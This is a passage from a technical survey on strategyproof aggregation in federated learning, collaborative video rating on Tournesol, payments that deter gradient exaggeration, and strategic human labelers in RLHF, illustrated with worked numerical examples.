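The exaggeration brings the personal model much closer to 1, even though a loss with one parameter splits trivially. With an absolute penalty, the honest report would have produced exactly 1. The smooth penalty suits users with little data, who depend most on others' contributions, but it leaves their personal models open to manipulation. The result for the global model does not have this problem.

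### Models that do not split

Linear and logistic regression generally meet the first condition and fail the second. In linear regression, a user's loss is the sum of (q·w − a)² over queries q and answers a. Expanding the square gives terms of the form 2qᵢqⱼwᵢwⱼ, which couple the parameters. These terms cancel only if, for every pair of features, the products qᵢqⱼ sum to zero over the user's queries. In a moderation filter, comment length and number of insults would probably fail this test, because longer comments have room for more insults.

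Logistic regression fails the condition whenever a query involves more than one feature, because the loss is a curved function of the whole sum q·w. The last layer of a language model fails it for the same reason. The condition holds if each query concerns a single parameter, for example when members state separately how severe a slur, a threat or a piece of spam must be before the filter removes it.

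Only the other users' losses need to split, because the strategic user's own loss drops out in the second step of the proof. If the data keep all the other local models at their users' preferred models, the others' combined loss is close to a sum of coordinate gaps, which splits automatically. With an odd number of users, the global model is then close to the coordinate-wise median. In the example with the steep line, the strategic user gains by lying because the honest users' local models can still move.

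Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest a repair for the general case, which gives each user a different set of axes.

1. Compute the global model without user k.
2. At that point, compute the Hessian H of the others' combined loss.
3. Find the rotation Q that turns the principal directions of H into coordinate axes.
4. Apply user k's penalty to the entries of Q(wₖ − ρ) instead of wₖ − ρ.

With many users, the others' loss is approximately quadratic near the outcome, as it is for the geometric median. In the rotated coordinates, this quadratic has no cross terms, and the strategyproofness theorem approximately applies.

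The paper does not bound the error from the quadratic approximation, and it gives no method for computing the rotations. Computing them is circular, because user k's rotation depends on the other users' penalties, which depend on those users' rotations. User k's data also enter everyone else's Hessian, so a lie could change other users' axes and thereby influence the outcome. The size of H is another obstacle, since it has four trillion entries for a layer with two million weights.

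### Crookedness

Without rotations, Licchavi may still limit how much users gain. Farhadkhani and colleagues study this case by replacing all other users with the quadratic function ½ρᵀHρ, where H is positive definite. If the strategic user submits the model s, the result is the ρ that minimises ‖ρ − s‖₁ + ½ρᵀHρ, where ‖ρ − s‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates of ρ and s. The user can achieve any ρ for which every entry of Hρ is between −1 and 1. These ρ form a stretched and slanted cube whose shape depends on H.

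They prove that no lie brings a strategic gain above 1 + crook(H), where the crookedness of H is

crook(H) = max over x of min over y of ‖x‖‖Hy‖/(xᵀHy) − 1.

Here y must have the same sign as x in every coordinate, including zeros where x has zeros, and xᵀHy must be positive.

In the proof, x is the gap between an honest outcome and the user's preferred model. Where an entry of x is non-zero, the user pulls at full strength, so the outcome lies on a face of the slanted cube. Each choice of y combines these faces into one flat surface that touches the cube at the honest outcome and is perpendicular to Hy. As in the proof for the geometric median, the user cannot lie to bring the outcome closer to the preferred model than this surface, which is xᵀHy/‖Hy‖ away from it. Dividing the honest outcome's distance, ‖x‖, by the surface's distance gives the fraction in the formula, and the best choice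 of y gives the tightest limit.

Skewness, the corresponding measure for the geometric median, uses the same fraction with y = x. Crookedness minimises the fraction over y, and y = x is always allowed, so crookedness never exceeds skewness. If H is diagonal, choosing y = H⁻¹x gives Hy = x, so crookedness is zero.

How much smaller crookedness is depends on the axes. The table shows values for a matrix with eigenvalues 0.2 and 2.

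| Angle between the axes and H's principal directions | Skewness | Crookedness |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.74 | 0 |
| 17.5° | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 45° | 0.74 | 0.29 |

At 45 degrees, H has 1.1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. A user who prefers (3.75, −2.25) and reports honestly gets (2.75, −2.25), which is at distance 1. Reporting about (3.15, −2.74) instead moves the outcome to that point and reduces the distance to 0.77. This is a gain by a factor of 1.29, the most that the theorem allows. At 17.5 degrees, the advantage over skewness disappears.

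Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that the coordinate-wise median and its variants are essentially more strategyproof than the geometric median. This holds if both rules have the same Hessian H, but for a real population they generally do not, because H comes from the penalty each rule uses. The same population could produce a round Hessian under one rule and a stretched one under the other.

The theorem also covers only an exactly quadratic opponent. For the geometric median, El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that a large population behaves almost like a quadratic opponent, but Farhadkhani and colleagues leave the corresponding proof for Licchavi to future work. Their asymptotic definition also poses a problem because it allows an additive error ε. As the population grows, one user's achievable set should shrink until it is smaller than any given ε. Licchavi would then satisfy the definition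 with α = 0 whatever its crookedness, which is informative only about the ratio of distances.

### A test on tweets

Farhadkhani and colleagues also compared Licchavi with the squared penalty to test whether Licchavi's penalty makes a model less accurate. They used a small language model that predicts the next word from a vocabulary of 10,000, with about five million parameters and two recurrent layers, which read a text one word at a time. After training it on other text, they fine-tuned its last layer on 20 million tweets that 100 users posted during the 2016 US presidential election. They set λ to 1 and δ to 10.

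The experiment measured how often the correct next word was among the model's three most likely predictions on a separate set of tweets. Both methods improved the global model by similar amounts. This suggests that capping each user's influence reduces accuracy only slightly when users differ as much as these did. However, none of the 100 users behaved strategically, so the experiment did not test whether users could gain by lying. The strategyproofness theorem does not cover this model, because the model's loss does not split by coordinate.

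### How Tournesol limits influence

Tournesol is a live platform where volunteers decide together which YouTube videos should be recommended more often. They compare pairs of videos, and the platform combines their judgments in four steps, described in *Tournesol* (2022).

1. It gives contributors voting rights based on their email domains and on other people vouching for them, which makes fake accounts less useful.
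2. A statistical model turns each contributor's comparisons into scores for the videos.
3. An algorithm puts all contributors' scores on a common scale.
4. The platform combines the scores for each video and converts the result into a readable number.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) introduces the scaling algorithm, Mehestan, for votes in which most people rate only a few of the options. An ordinary median is unsafe in such votes because an option, such as a video, may have no honest ratings, and a malicious user who is its only voter then determines its score. The median is still strategyproof in this case, since strategyproofness limits what voters gain by lying but doesn't limit their influence.

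Allouah and colleagues therefore aim for a different property, which they call Lipschitz resilience. A voting system is L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one user changes each score by less than L. A group of F malicious users can then shift a score by at most F·L.

To achieve this, they replace the median with a regularised median, the z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σₖ |z − xₖ|,

where the xₖ are the scores that users gave the video. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and users overcome it only in sufficient numbers. With L = 0.1, the preferred values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 give the following results.

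| Users at each value | Total users | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 2 |
| 100 | 500 | 3 |

On its own, this rule is strategyproof for a user who wants a video's score as close as possible to some value. The other users' ratings and the quadratic term together form a strictly convex function, so the interval argument from Licchavi applies.

The scaling step does not preserve this property. Mehestan first rescales each user's scores so the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then compares users who rated the same videos and adjusts their scales, using an average that clips extreme values. The clipping range widens as more users take part, so in a large group the result is the plain average.

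Suppose 1,000 users give video P a score of 0 and video X a score of 1. One more user rates only P and a third video, R, and prefers R. If this user is honest, everyone's score for P is 0, and X gets a score of 1. If the user falsely puts P above R, their score for P becomes 1. Mehestan then raises all the other users' scores by 1/1,001 to correct for their apparent harshness. The score of X rises to about 1.001, although the liar never rated it. The manipulation works even with L = 0.1, so Mehestan is not strategyproof for someone who wants to promote X.

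The gain from lying is tiny, and resilience limits it. A single user's honest report and their lie each change a score by less than L compared with no report, so lying instead of reporting honestly can bring the score closer to the user's preferred value by less than 2L. This limit is additive, like the one in ε-strategyproofness, and grows to 2F·L for someone with F equal accounts.

A small L requires many participants. Allouah and colleagues prove that if users have the same underlying preferences but express them on different scales, Mehestan recovers those preferences once each option has more than (8/L)·r² ratings, where r is the largest difference between two options' true scores divided by the smallest non-zero one. The proof also assumes that every two users have rated at least two options in common and given them different scores. For true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, r is 4, so more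 than 1,280 ratings per option are enough when L = 0.1, though fewer may also be enough.

In simulations with 150 voters and 300 options, setting L = 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest. It helped considerably when malicious voters all submitted the same random scores, whereas Mehestan without a limit on influence did poorly. With very few ratings per voter, a simpler method that stretches each voter's scores and takes medians did better than Mehestan. These simulations do not measure how much voters could gain by lying strategically, because the malicious voters did not choose their scores to promote anything.

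The current software differs from the 2022 algorithm in some details. Tournesol's *Pipeline*, the documentation for its open-source package Solidago, lists a regularised 20% quantile instead of the median as the default for combining scores. With enough raters, a video's score is then roughly the value that a fifth of their scores fall below, so a video needs broad approval to score well. The default limit on a user's influence is 0.1 in this step and in each of three scaling steps. One user may still move a published score by more than 0.1, because a user can affect several steps and the software rescales the scores at the end.

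Tournesol is therefore designed to guarantee bounded influence, and the documentation and research contain no claim of strategyproofness. Allouah and colleagues leave the question of whether their system is strategyproof for future work.

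## Payments for honest gradients

An operator who wants honest reports can keep the ordinary average and charge users who exaggerate. Chakarov and colleagues study such charges for users who only want the global model to be accurate on their own data. These users don't want to harm anyone, but they have a reason to lie if their data differ.

### Scaling up a gradient

In their example, four users train a model with one parameter x, and their losses are

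F₁ = x², F₂ = (x − 1)² + 1, F₃ = 3(x − 2)² + 2, F₄ = (x − 0.5)² + 3.

If all users send their true gradients, training minimises the average loss and ends at x = 5/4. User 1 would prefer x = 0, so they send three times their true gradient in every round. This has the same effect as replacing their loss with 3x², so training ends at x = 15/16.

| User | Preferred x | Loss at 5/4 | Loss at 15/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
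| 1 | 0 | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.69 | 5.39 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Average | 1.25 | 2.47 | 2.62 |

Only user 3 is worse off, but by more than the other three users gain combined. Under honest reporting, user 3 had the most influence because its steeper loss function produces larger gradients. Tripling its gradients gives user 1 as much influence as user 3.

If user 1 multiplies their gradient by a, training ends at 7.5/(a + 5), which approaches 0 as a grows but never reaches it. User 1's own gradient is zero at x = 0, so no multiple of it can cancel the other users' gradients there. Scaling therefore gives a user less control than sending an arbitrary vector, which would let them set the average to any value.

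Scaling gradients by a given factor also helps a user less as more users join. Chen and Wang analyse users who each want the model to match the mean of their own data. In the long run, a user who scales their gradients by a factor a reduces their squared error to (n/(a + n − 1))² of what it would be if they reported honestly, where n is the number of users. With five users, tripling the gradient roughly halves the error. With 1,000 users, tripling removes only 0.4% of the error, and halving the error takes a factor of about 415.

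When all users scale their reports, they can all end up worse off than if everyone had been honest. Chakarov and colleagues work out the equilibrium when users estimate means in a single round. Suppose many users have equal amounts of data, and their means vary as much around a common centre as that centre varies around zero. In equilibrium, each user doubles their report, and each one's expected squared error is twice what it would be if everyone were honest. If all users have the same mean, the conflict between them disappears.

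### Charging for large updates

Let sᵢ be the vector that user i sends in a round. The server charges user i

C(‖sᵢ‖² − (1/(n − 1)) Σ ‖sⱼ‖²),

where the sum runs over the other users and C sets the price. Users whose updates are larger than the others' pay, and the rest receive money. The payments add up to zero, because ‖sᵢ‖² counts once in user i's own charge and −1/(n − 1) times in each of the n − 1 other charges. The operator therefore makes no profit from lies.

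One round of the four-user example shows how the charge works. If training starts at x = 2 with a step size of 1/3, the honest gradients are 4, 2, 0 and 3, and one step moves the model to x = 5/4. If user 1 multiplies their gradient by a, the model moves to (19 − 4a)/12 instead, and their update has squared length 16a². The table shows user 1's best choice of a at different prices, assuming one unit of loss is worth one unit of money.

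| Price C | User 1's best factor | Resulting x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.026 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.39 |

The charge stops user 1 from exaggerating once the price C reaches 0.026, but at higher prices user 1 does better by understating the gradient. No single price makes exact honesty optimal for every user, because the price that does so is about 0.010 for user 2 and 0.021 for user 4. Chakarov and colleagues exclude understatement by assuming that a is at least 1.

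Their proof compares a benefit that grows in proportion to the lie with a charge that grows with its square. Let d be the root-mean-square length of what the user adds by scaling up the gradient. The addition improves the user's reward from the final model by at most Kd, where K depends on the step size, the number of users and how sharply the reward depends on the model. It raises the charge by at least Cd², because a² − 1 is at least (a − 1)² whenever a is at least 1. The net gain is therefore at most

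Kd − Cd²,

which is positive only if d is below K/C. If the server sets C = K/ε, no lie with d above ε pays, and no lie in that round can gain more than Kε. The same argument covers users who add random noise.

### The guarantees and their limits

This argument leads to two guarantees. In the Bayesian sense, lying can raise a user's expected utility by at most √2·L·G·ε/n, where L limits how fast the reward changes with the model and G adds up the effects of all the rounds. In addition, the user's best strategy is within ε of honesty in each round. Both guarantees depend on the following assumptions:

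- Each user's expected loss is smooth and strongly convex.
- All the other users are honest.
- The user can only scale up the gradient or add noise, with the exceptions mentioned earlier. The amounts may be random or depend on earlier rounds.

The first guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer. The proof bounds how far a training run drifts from an honest one after a participant lies. Each later round multiplies the bound on the squared distance between the two runs by 2(1 − 2ηm + η²H²), where η is the step size and m and H are the smallest and largest curvatures of the losses. This factor approaches 2 with the shrinking step sizes in the paper's convergence theorem, and a hundred rounds at that rate would multiply the bound on the distance itself by about 10¹⁵. Real runs should not drift apart like this, because the effects of early disturbances tend to fade in strongly convex training.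 The leading factor of 2 comes from a loose inequality in the proof, but it makes the formal guarantee almost useless for long runs.

Enforcing honesty more strictly also costs more. With C = K/ε, the bound on a user's total payment includes a term proportional to the users' heterogeneity divided by nε, so making ε ten times smaller can make payments ten times larger. The published bound omits the division by ε, apparently by mistake. If the heterogeneity and the number of rounds stay fixed, the bound on each user's payment falls in proportion to 1/n.

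Chakarov and colleagues also prove that if everyone is approximately honest, the expected excess loss after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/T. But they treat the remaining exaggeration as random noise in the proof. A user who always scales up their gradients by 5% biases the average gradient, which moves the point where training ends.

### Tests with three users

Chakarov and colleagues tested the payments on neural networks, whose losses are not convex. They used handwritten characters from FeMNIST, Twitter posts labelled by sentiment, and Shakespeare's plays, where the model predicts the next character of text. For each dataset, they divided the people behind the data, such as FeMNIST's 3,597 writers, into three groups and treated each group as one user. One user scaled up their gradient by a fixed factor throughout training, while the other two were honest.

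Without payments, scaling up gradients helped the strategic user on FeMNIST and Shakespeare but made little difference on Twitter. With a high enough price, scaling up reduced the user's utility on all three datasets. The payments also worked when users took several local steps per round. All these runs used a constant price instead of the theoretical formula, and each user had a third of the influence, far more than a phone owner would have.

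Scaling had a smaller effect when the server took the coordinate-wise median of the gradients instead of the average, likely in part because scaling never changes the sign of a gradient's entries. With an odd number of users, training under the median can stop only where, for each parameter, fewer than half the entries are positive and fewer than half are negative. If gradients are exact, scaling cannot change which points meet this condition. It can still change the path that training takes, and random variation in the gradients can give scaling further influence.

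### Payments between neighbours

Chen and Wang design payments for users who train without a server. In each round, a user mixes their model with those of their neighbours, takes a step against their own gradient and sends the result to the neighbours. Since neighbours never see each other's gradients, the payment depends on how abruptly each model changes. Let wᵢ(t) be user i's model in round t, and let

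Δᵢ = ‖wᵢ(t + 1) − 2wᵢ(t) + wᵢ(t − 1)‖².

User i pays neighbour j the amount C(Δᵢ − Δⱼ), or receives money if the amount is negative. Both neighbours already have the models needed to check the amount. One neighbour receives what the other pays, so the payments balance without a server.

Δᵢ measures how much the latest step differs from the previous one. Chen and Wang estimate that honest training contributes a term of order η⁴, while a lie that begins in the current round contributes one of order η². With a step size η of 0.01, these terms are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, ignoring constants. If the payment depended only on the length of the latest step, both terms would be of order η², and the lie would be much harder to distinguish from honest training.

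The estimate for honest training assumes that a user's gradient changes smoothly between rounds, but gradients computed from fresh batches of examples also vary at random. A lie is also harder to detect when the user repeats it every round than when it is new. Suppose a user's gradient stays the same and they triple it in every round. Their model moves three times as far each time, but the steps are equal, so Δᵢ is zero after the first tripled step. In practice, tripling the gradient also triples its random variation, which raises Δᵢ.

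Chen and Wang prove that a user's total expected gain from lying stays finite even if training never ends. The step size shrinks as 1/(t + 1)^v, so later lies move the model less. The price C rises over time, so the largest lie that could still pay shrinks as δ/(t + 1)^r, where the designer of the scheme chooses δ. The possible gain in round t is at most proportional to the product of these two terms,

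δ/(t + 1)^(v + r).

The theorem requires v + r > 1, which makes the sum over all rounds finite. With the values in the FeMNIST test, v = 0.55 and r = 0.51, the sum is about 17δ. If the profitable lies did not shrink, the sum would grow without limit.

The proof must also show that later rounds do not greatly magnify an early lie. Chen and Wang use a tighter bound on the distance between two runs, in which each round multiplies the squared distance by 1 + cη², for some constant c, instead of by about 2. When v is above ½, the squared step sizes have a finite sum, so the product of these factors stays finite. The losses need only be convex, and training converges to the exact minimum of the average loss. The assumptions about users' behaviour are much the same as in the scheme with a server.

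Chen and Wang tested their scheme on FeMNIST and Shakespeare with five users in a ring, two of them strategic. Without payments, the strategic pair gained by scaling up their gradients or adding noise, and the models became less accurate. A high enough price made honesty the pair's best choice, and payments reduced the damage to accuracy. This result goes slightly beyond the theorem, since each strategic user faced another strategic user. However, the price in the accuracy test rose only as (t + 1)^0.08, and the theorem requires about (t + 1)^1.06.

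### Competitors

Firms in the same market may want a good model for themselves and bad ones for their rivals. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) define each user's reward as the other users' average squared error minus λ times that user's own. They begin with a single round in which users estimate a common mean.

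A user can add random noise to their report and then subtract that noise from the average the server returns, so the noise harms only the others. As long as a user gives the shared average any weight, their rivals gain by adding more noise. Therefore, no equilibrium exists in which every user's distortion stays finite.

To prevent this, the server charges each user C times the squared distance between their report and the average report, and divides each user's charge equally among the others. Noise of variance α² raises every rival's squared error by α²/n² and the liar's net payment by

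Cα²((n − 1)² − 1)/n².

With five users, a user who lies gains α²/25 and pays 15Cα²/25, so honesty is an equilibrium if C is above 1/15. With two users, no value of C makes honesty an equilibrium, because noise in one report moves both reports equally far from the average.

When everyone is honest, expected payments are zero, because the theory assumes that all users' data come from the same population. Five users then do better together than alone if λ, which measures how much they care about their own accuracy, is above 0.31.

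Dorner and colleagues also propose a non-monetary penalty, in which the server adds noise to the estimate it returns to a user, in proportion to how far that user's report was from the average. The researchers found an error in the original theorem when they tried to formalise the paper in the proof checker Lean with a language model. It failed because a user could ignore the server's estimate, rely on their own data and send unlimited noise without harming themselves. The corrected theorem assumes that users always give the server's estimate some minimum weight. With five users, λ = 1 and C = 1, this minimum is about 18%. The penalty also adds noise to the estimates honest users receive, because their reports differ from the average too. In the same example, honest users give the server's estimate a weight of only one half.

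For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues limit how much noise a rational user adds, whatever the other users do. The schemes of Chakarov and colleagues and of Chen and Wang guarantee this only when the other users are honest. However, Dorner and colleagues assume that users can only add noise, in amounts they choose in advance, and that all users have the same expected loss.

In the FeMNIST experiments, a high enough price made it best for users to add almost no noise. At four times a price that already deterred strong noise, 90% of honest users paid less than 0.006 in total. For comparison, the strong noise raised the model's loss by 0.042. Taking the median of the gradients reduced the harm from a given amount of noise, but users could do as much damage as before by adding more noise.

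### Users who supply too little data

Collecting and labelling data costs money, so users may also leave the work to others. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) studies users who each need the model's error on their own data to be below some threshold.

One of their examples has only two kinds of case. Suppose 98% of Alice's cases are of the first kind and 98% of Bob's are of the second, and each needs a model that handles both. If each labels one random case, they have a 96% chance of covering both kinds. If Bob labels nothing, Alice must label 149 cases to have a 95% chance. This wasteful outcome is an equilibrium, because Alice cannot label fewer cases without falling below 95% and Bob has no reason to label any.

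A planner could assign each user a number of examples to contribute, but users might misreport what their data are like to get a smaller share of the work. Procaccia and colleagues prevent this by reimbursing each user's full cost, plus or minus a constant. Users then don't care how much they contribute, and an honest report ensures that the final model meets their threshold. The rule is strategyproof whatever the others report, but the planner must know the cost per example and verify that users deliver what they owe. The rule also needs outside money, unless the constants recover the cost from the users.

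The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments used in regression could also deter such lies, but they require finding the cheapest division of work, which is computationally hard. Procaccia and colleagues use an approximate method instead. Under this method, reimbursement is essentially the only strategyproof payment for two users if payments depend on a user's report only through the assigned contributions. The proof applies when those contributions are large enough.

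*Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (Zhang, Wei and Berry, 2021) adapts Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments to users who disagree about the model itself. The standard method solves one training problem with all users and another for each user left out, so a million users would require a million and one training problems. It also requires users to reveal their losses, which may expose private data. The paper approximates the payments with a method whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, and offers a second version that adds noise to protect privacy.

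### Who ends up paying

Honest users also pay for large updates. In the four-user example, the honest gradients at x = 5/4 are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5. User 3 pays 17.3C in that round, and the other three receive money. Training has finished because the average gradient is zero, but user 3 would pay the same amount in every further round unless the price fell. User 3 is also the user harmed when user 1 exaggerates.

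User 3 could send a gradient of zero and receive 2.9C instead. Chen and Wang argue that withholding gradients is a poor strategy because it reduces the user's influence on the model and does not reliably reduce payments in their scheme. But they acknowledge that a malicious user who doesn't care about the model might collect money by always sending very small gradients.

Dorner and colleagues similarly warn that, under their own scheme, honest users may owe large sums because of chance differences in their data, which is especially unfair to individuals who can't predict the cost. People with unusual data may stay away, although their data is often the most useful for training a model. Zhang and colleagues find that users with less typical data and relatively many examples already have the strongest incentive to tamper or leave, so charging them more could drive out valuable contributors.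 Dorner and colleagues recommend keeping prices low and using payments only between firms.

The price is also hard to set. The formula of Chakarov and colleagues requires the curvature of the losses and an upper limit, in money, on how much any user values a change in the model. Neither is easy to know for a neural network. If a company values changes ten times as much as the operator assumed, the argument rules out only lies more than ten times as large as the intended limit. In a dispute over content moderation, a rich participant could pay the charge to gain influence.

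Someone with several accounts pays less, because part of each charge returns to their other accounts. Under the rule of Chakarov and colleagues, a person who controls k of n accounts pays only (n − k)/(n − 1) of the normal price for a larger update, or about half with 50 of 100 accounts. Dorner and colleagues expect their charge to withstand small coalitions, but a large coalition could shift the average towards its own reports and reduce its members' penalties.

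## Human feedback from strategic labelers

Charging participants suits firms that exchange gradients better than people who compare a chatbot's answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical and look for a training method that keeps labelers honest without using any. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an algorithm uses labelers' comparisons to estimate how much reward each response deserves and trains the model to produce responses with high rewards.

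### What a labeler can misreport

Each response to a prompt has a vector of known features φ, such as its accuracy and length. Labeler i weights these features by θᵢ, and the labeler's reward is the weighted sum θᵢ · φ. If two responses differ in reward by g, the labeler picks the higher-reward one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Under this rule, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability is 73% for a gap of 1 and 98% for a gap of 4. The algorithm therefore infers how strong a preference is from how consistently the labeler chooses.

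Each labeler receives a fixed set of n comparisons and controls only the answers. A labeler can lie by answering as someone with different weights would, or exaggerate a real preference just by choosing more consistently.

The k labelers jointly determine one policy, the rule by which the model chooses its responses. If z is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, labeler i's utility is θᵢ · z, and welfare is the average of the labelers' utilities. Utility therefore depends on the model's responses rather than on the distance between its parameters and a labeler's preferred vector.

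### One labeler against four

A simple method estimates each labeler's weights and chooses the policy with the highest total reward. Suppose five labelers each have a weight vector of length at most 4. Four care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1. The fifth cares only about the model mentioning a certain brand, also with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points. The model can give one of two responses.

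| Response | Accuracy | Brand | Bullet points | Total reward, all honest | Total reward after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | **3.6** | 3.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | **3.8** |

The fifth labeler gets a reward of 0 from A. Exaggerating their interest in the brand would not help, because B mentions it so little that even a weight of 4 adds only 0.4. But if they answer as though they cared only about bullet points, with a weight of 4, the model produces B. Their own reward rises from 0 to 0.1, while the true total falls from 3.6 to 0.1.

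Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that one labeler can destroy almost all the achievable welfare under Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that maximises total reward using cautious estimates. The attack works because the honest labelers' weights on accuracy are small, adding up to 4, which is the most that one labeler can claim. If each honest labeler gave accuracy a weight of 2, A would score 7.2 and the lie would fail.

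MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler, can also be manipulated. Suppose two labelers have weights (1, 0) and (½, ½), and the possible responses have features (½, ½) and (¾, 0). The first response gives both labelers ½, while the second gives the first labeler ¾ and the second labeler ⅜, so the method selects the first response. If the first labeler falsely reports (1, −1), their reward from the first response appears to be 0. The method then selects the second response, which raises their true reward from ½ to ¾.

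### The 1/k bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the optimal welfare in the worst case. Collecting more comparisons doesn't raise this bound. The proof relies on the same reduction from elections to training problems that they used to extend the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

1. Each candidate becomes a possible response to a single prompt and has a feature of its own, so labelers' weights can express any ranking.
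2. Each labeler gives their first choice a weight of 1, their second choice almost 1 and all the others almost 0.
3. By the random version of that theorem, a strategyproof method must then be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed candidates.
4. Suppose every labeler has a different first choice, but they all share the same second choice. The shared choice is worth almost k in total and any other response only about 1. Dictatorships never select it. If there are enough candidates, the two-candidate rules almost never select at least one of them, and the proof makes that one the shared second choice.

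A careful answer that every faction finds acceptable and none likes best would fit this description, so the bad case is not far-fetched.

When rewards are never negative, as in this proof, the server can reach the bound by picking one of the k labelers uniformly at random and returning that labeler's favourite response. No labeler gains by lying, and each gets their best outcome with probability 1/k, so expected welfare is at least 1/k of the optimum.

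### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and propose the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is here the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most probable. The method has five steps.

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from their own comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate that is very likely to contain the weights by which the labeler answered. With d features, its size shrinks in proportion to √(d/n).
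3. Choose one vector from each region and take the coordinate-wise median. Collect the medians from all possible choices.
4. Score every policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of these medians.
5. Output the policy with the highest score.

The pessimism in the fourth step guards against policies that look good only because the data say little about them.

In the brand example, the median of the true weights is (1, 0, 0) whether or not the fifth labeler lies, so the model keeps giving A. But the median alone does not make the method strategyproof. Suppose the model chooses between the earlier responses (½, ½) and (¾, 0), and three labelers have weights (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1). The median is (0.6, 0.4), which scores the first response at 0.5 and the second at 0.45. The first labeler prefers the second response, which their own weights score at 0.75, compared with 0.7 for the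 first. If they claim not to care about the second feature, the median becomes (0.6, 0) and the second response wins. The lie works because the model can only give more of one feature by giving less of the other.

Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out such trade-offs by assuming that the average feature vectors z of all possible policies fill a hyperrectangle. In the simplest case, this hyperrectangle contains every z whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The best policy for a given median then sets each feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative. With an odd number of labelers, this is the same as deciding each feature by a majority vote on the sign of its weight. If the algorithm could see the reported weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof.

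The assumption also excludes the elections behind the 1/k bound. In those elections, z lists the candidates' probabilities, which must add up to 1, so these vectors do not fill a box.

### How much a labeler can still gain

Labelers with weak preferences have a reason to exaggerate because the algorithm receives only noisy answers. Suppose a labeler's true weight on a feature is 0.05, and they answer 100 comparisons between responses that differ by 1 in that feature alone. The estimate of the weight has a standard error of about 0.2, so it has the wrong sign about 40% of the time. If the labeler answers as if the weight were 2, a wrong sign is extremely unlikely.

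Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i's gain from lying is at most

c · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where c is a constant. A hundred times as many comparisons cut this limit to about a tenth. The coverage coefficient κᵢ is large if the labeler's comparisons reveal little about some possible policy. Results on RLHF with honest labelers usually require good coverage only of the best policy, but here a lie could lead to any policy, so the data must cover them all. Labelers cannot change κᵢ, because they do not choose the comparisons.

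The constant may be large because it includes the factor 2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB), where L and B are the maximum allowed lengths of the feature and weight vectors. With L = 1 and B = 4, roughly as in the brand example, this factor is about 57. It grows quickly with LB because labelers with strong preferences almost always choose the same way, which makes it hard to tell exactly how strong their preferences are.

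If everyone is honest, the policy's welfare falls short of the optimum by at most

c · √(d log(k/δ)/k) + c · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ* measures how well the least informative labeler's data cover the optimal policy. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and the second comes from estimation errors. The same bound holds if labelers exaggerate their weights without changing the signs.

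Going from 10 labelers to 1,000 cuts the first term to about a tenth, but each labeler must answer 10,000 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing. The factor k is probably too pessimistic, because it comes from adding up all the labelers' errors, while the median weight of one feature can't move by more than the largest single error.

The first term has a more serious problem. The proof in the 2025 preprint assumes that the median of many labelers' weights approaches their average. This holds for symmetric distributions but not for every distribution the theorem allows. Suppose a third of the labelers have weights (3, −1, −1), a third (−1, 3, −1) and a third (−1, −1, 3). The average weight on every feature is ⅓, but the median is −1, so the method sets every feature to −1. This gives each labeler a utility of −1, whereas setting every feature to 1 would give each a utility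 of 1. Adding labelers or comparisons would not close this gap. All the labelers would also gain by agreeing to answer as though every weight were positive, so the method isn't group strategyproof.

### Whether a language model's features fill a box

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) works out which average feature vectors a model can achieve when every prompt offers two responses. Each prompt contributes a line segment parallel to the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The achievable set is the sum of these segments, a shape called a zonotope. For example, segments along (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to a square, while segments along (1, 0) and (1, 1) add up to a slanted parallelogram.

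The zonotope is a box with sides along the feature axes only if the two responses to each prompt differ in a single feature. Licchavi's losses split by coordinate under much the same condition. Real responses rarely meet this condition, because a longer answer is usually also more complete and less direct, and a more cautious one is often less specific. Training also commonly penalises a policy for moving far from the original model, which prevents it from reaching the corners of any box. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted sets of policies and non-linear rewards to future work.

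The assumption is therefore implausible for a general chatbot. It is easier to defend for a system with a few settings that its designers can change separately, such as how formal its replies are and whether they include sources.

### A vote on every prompt

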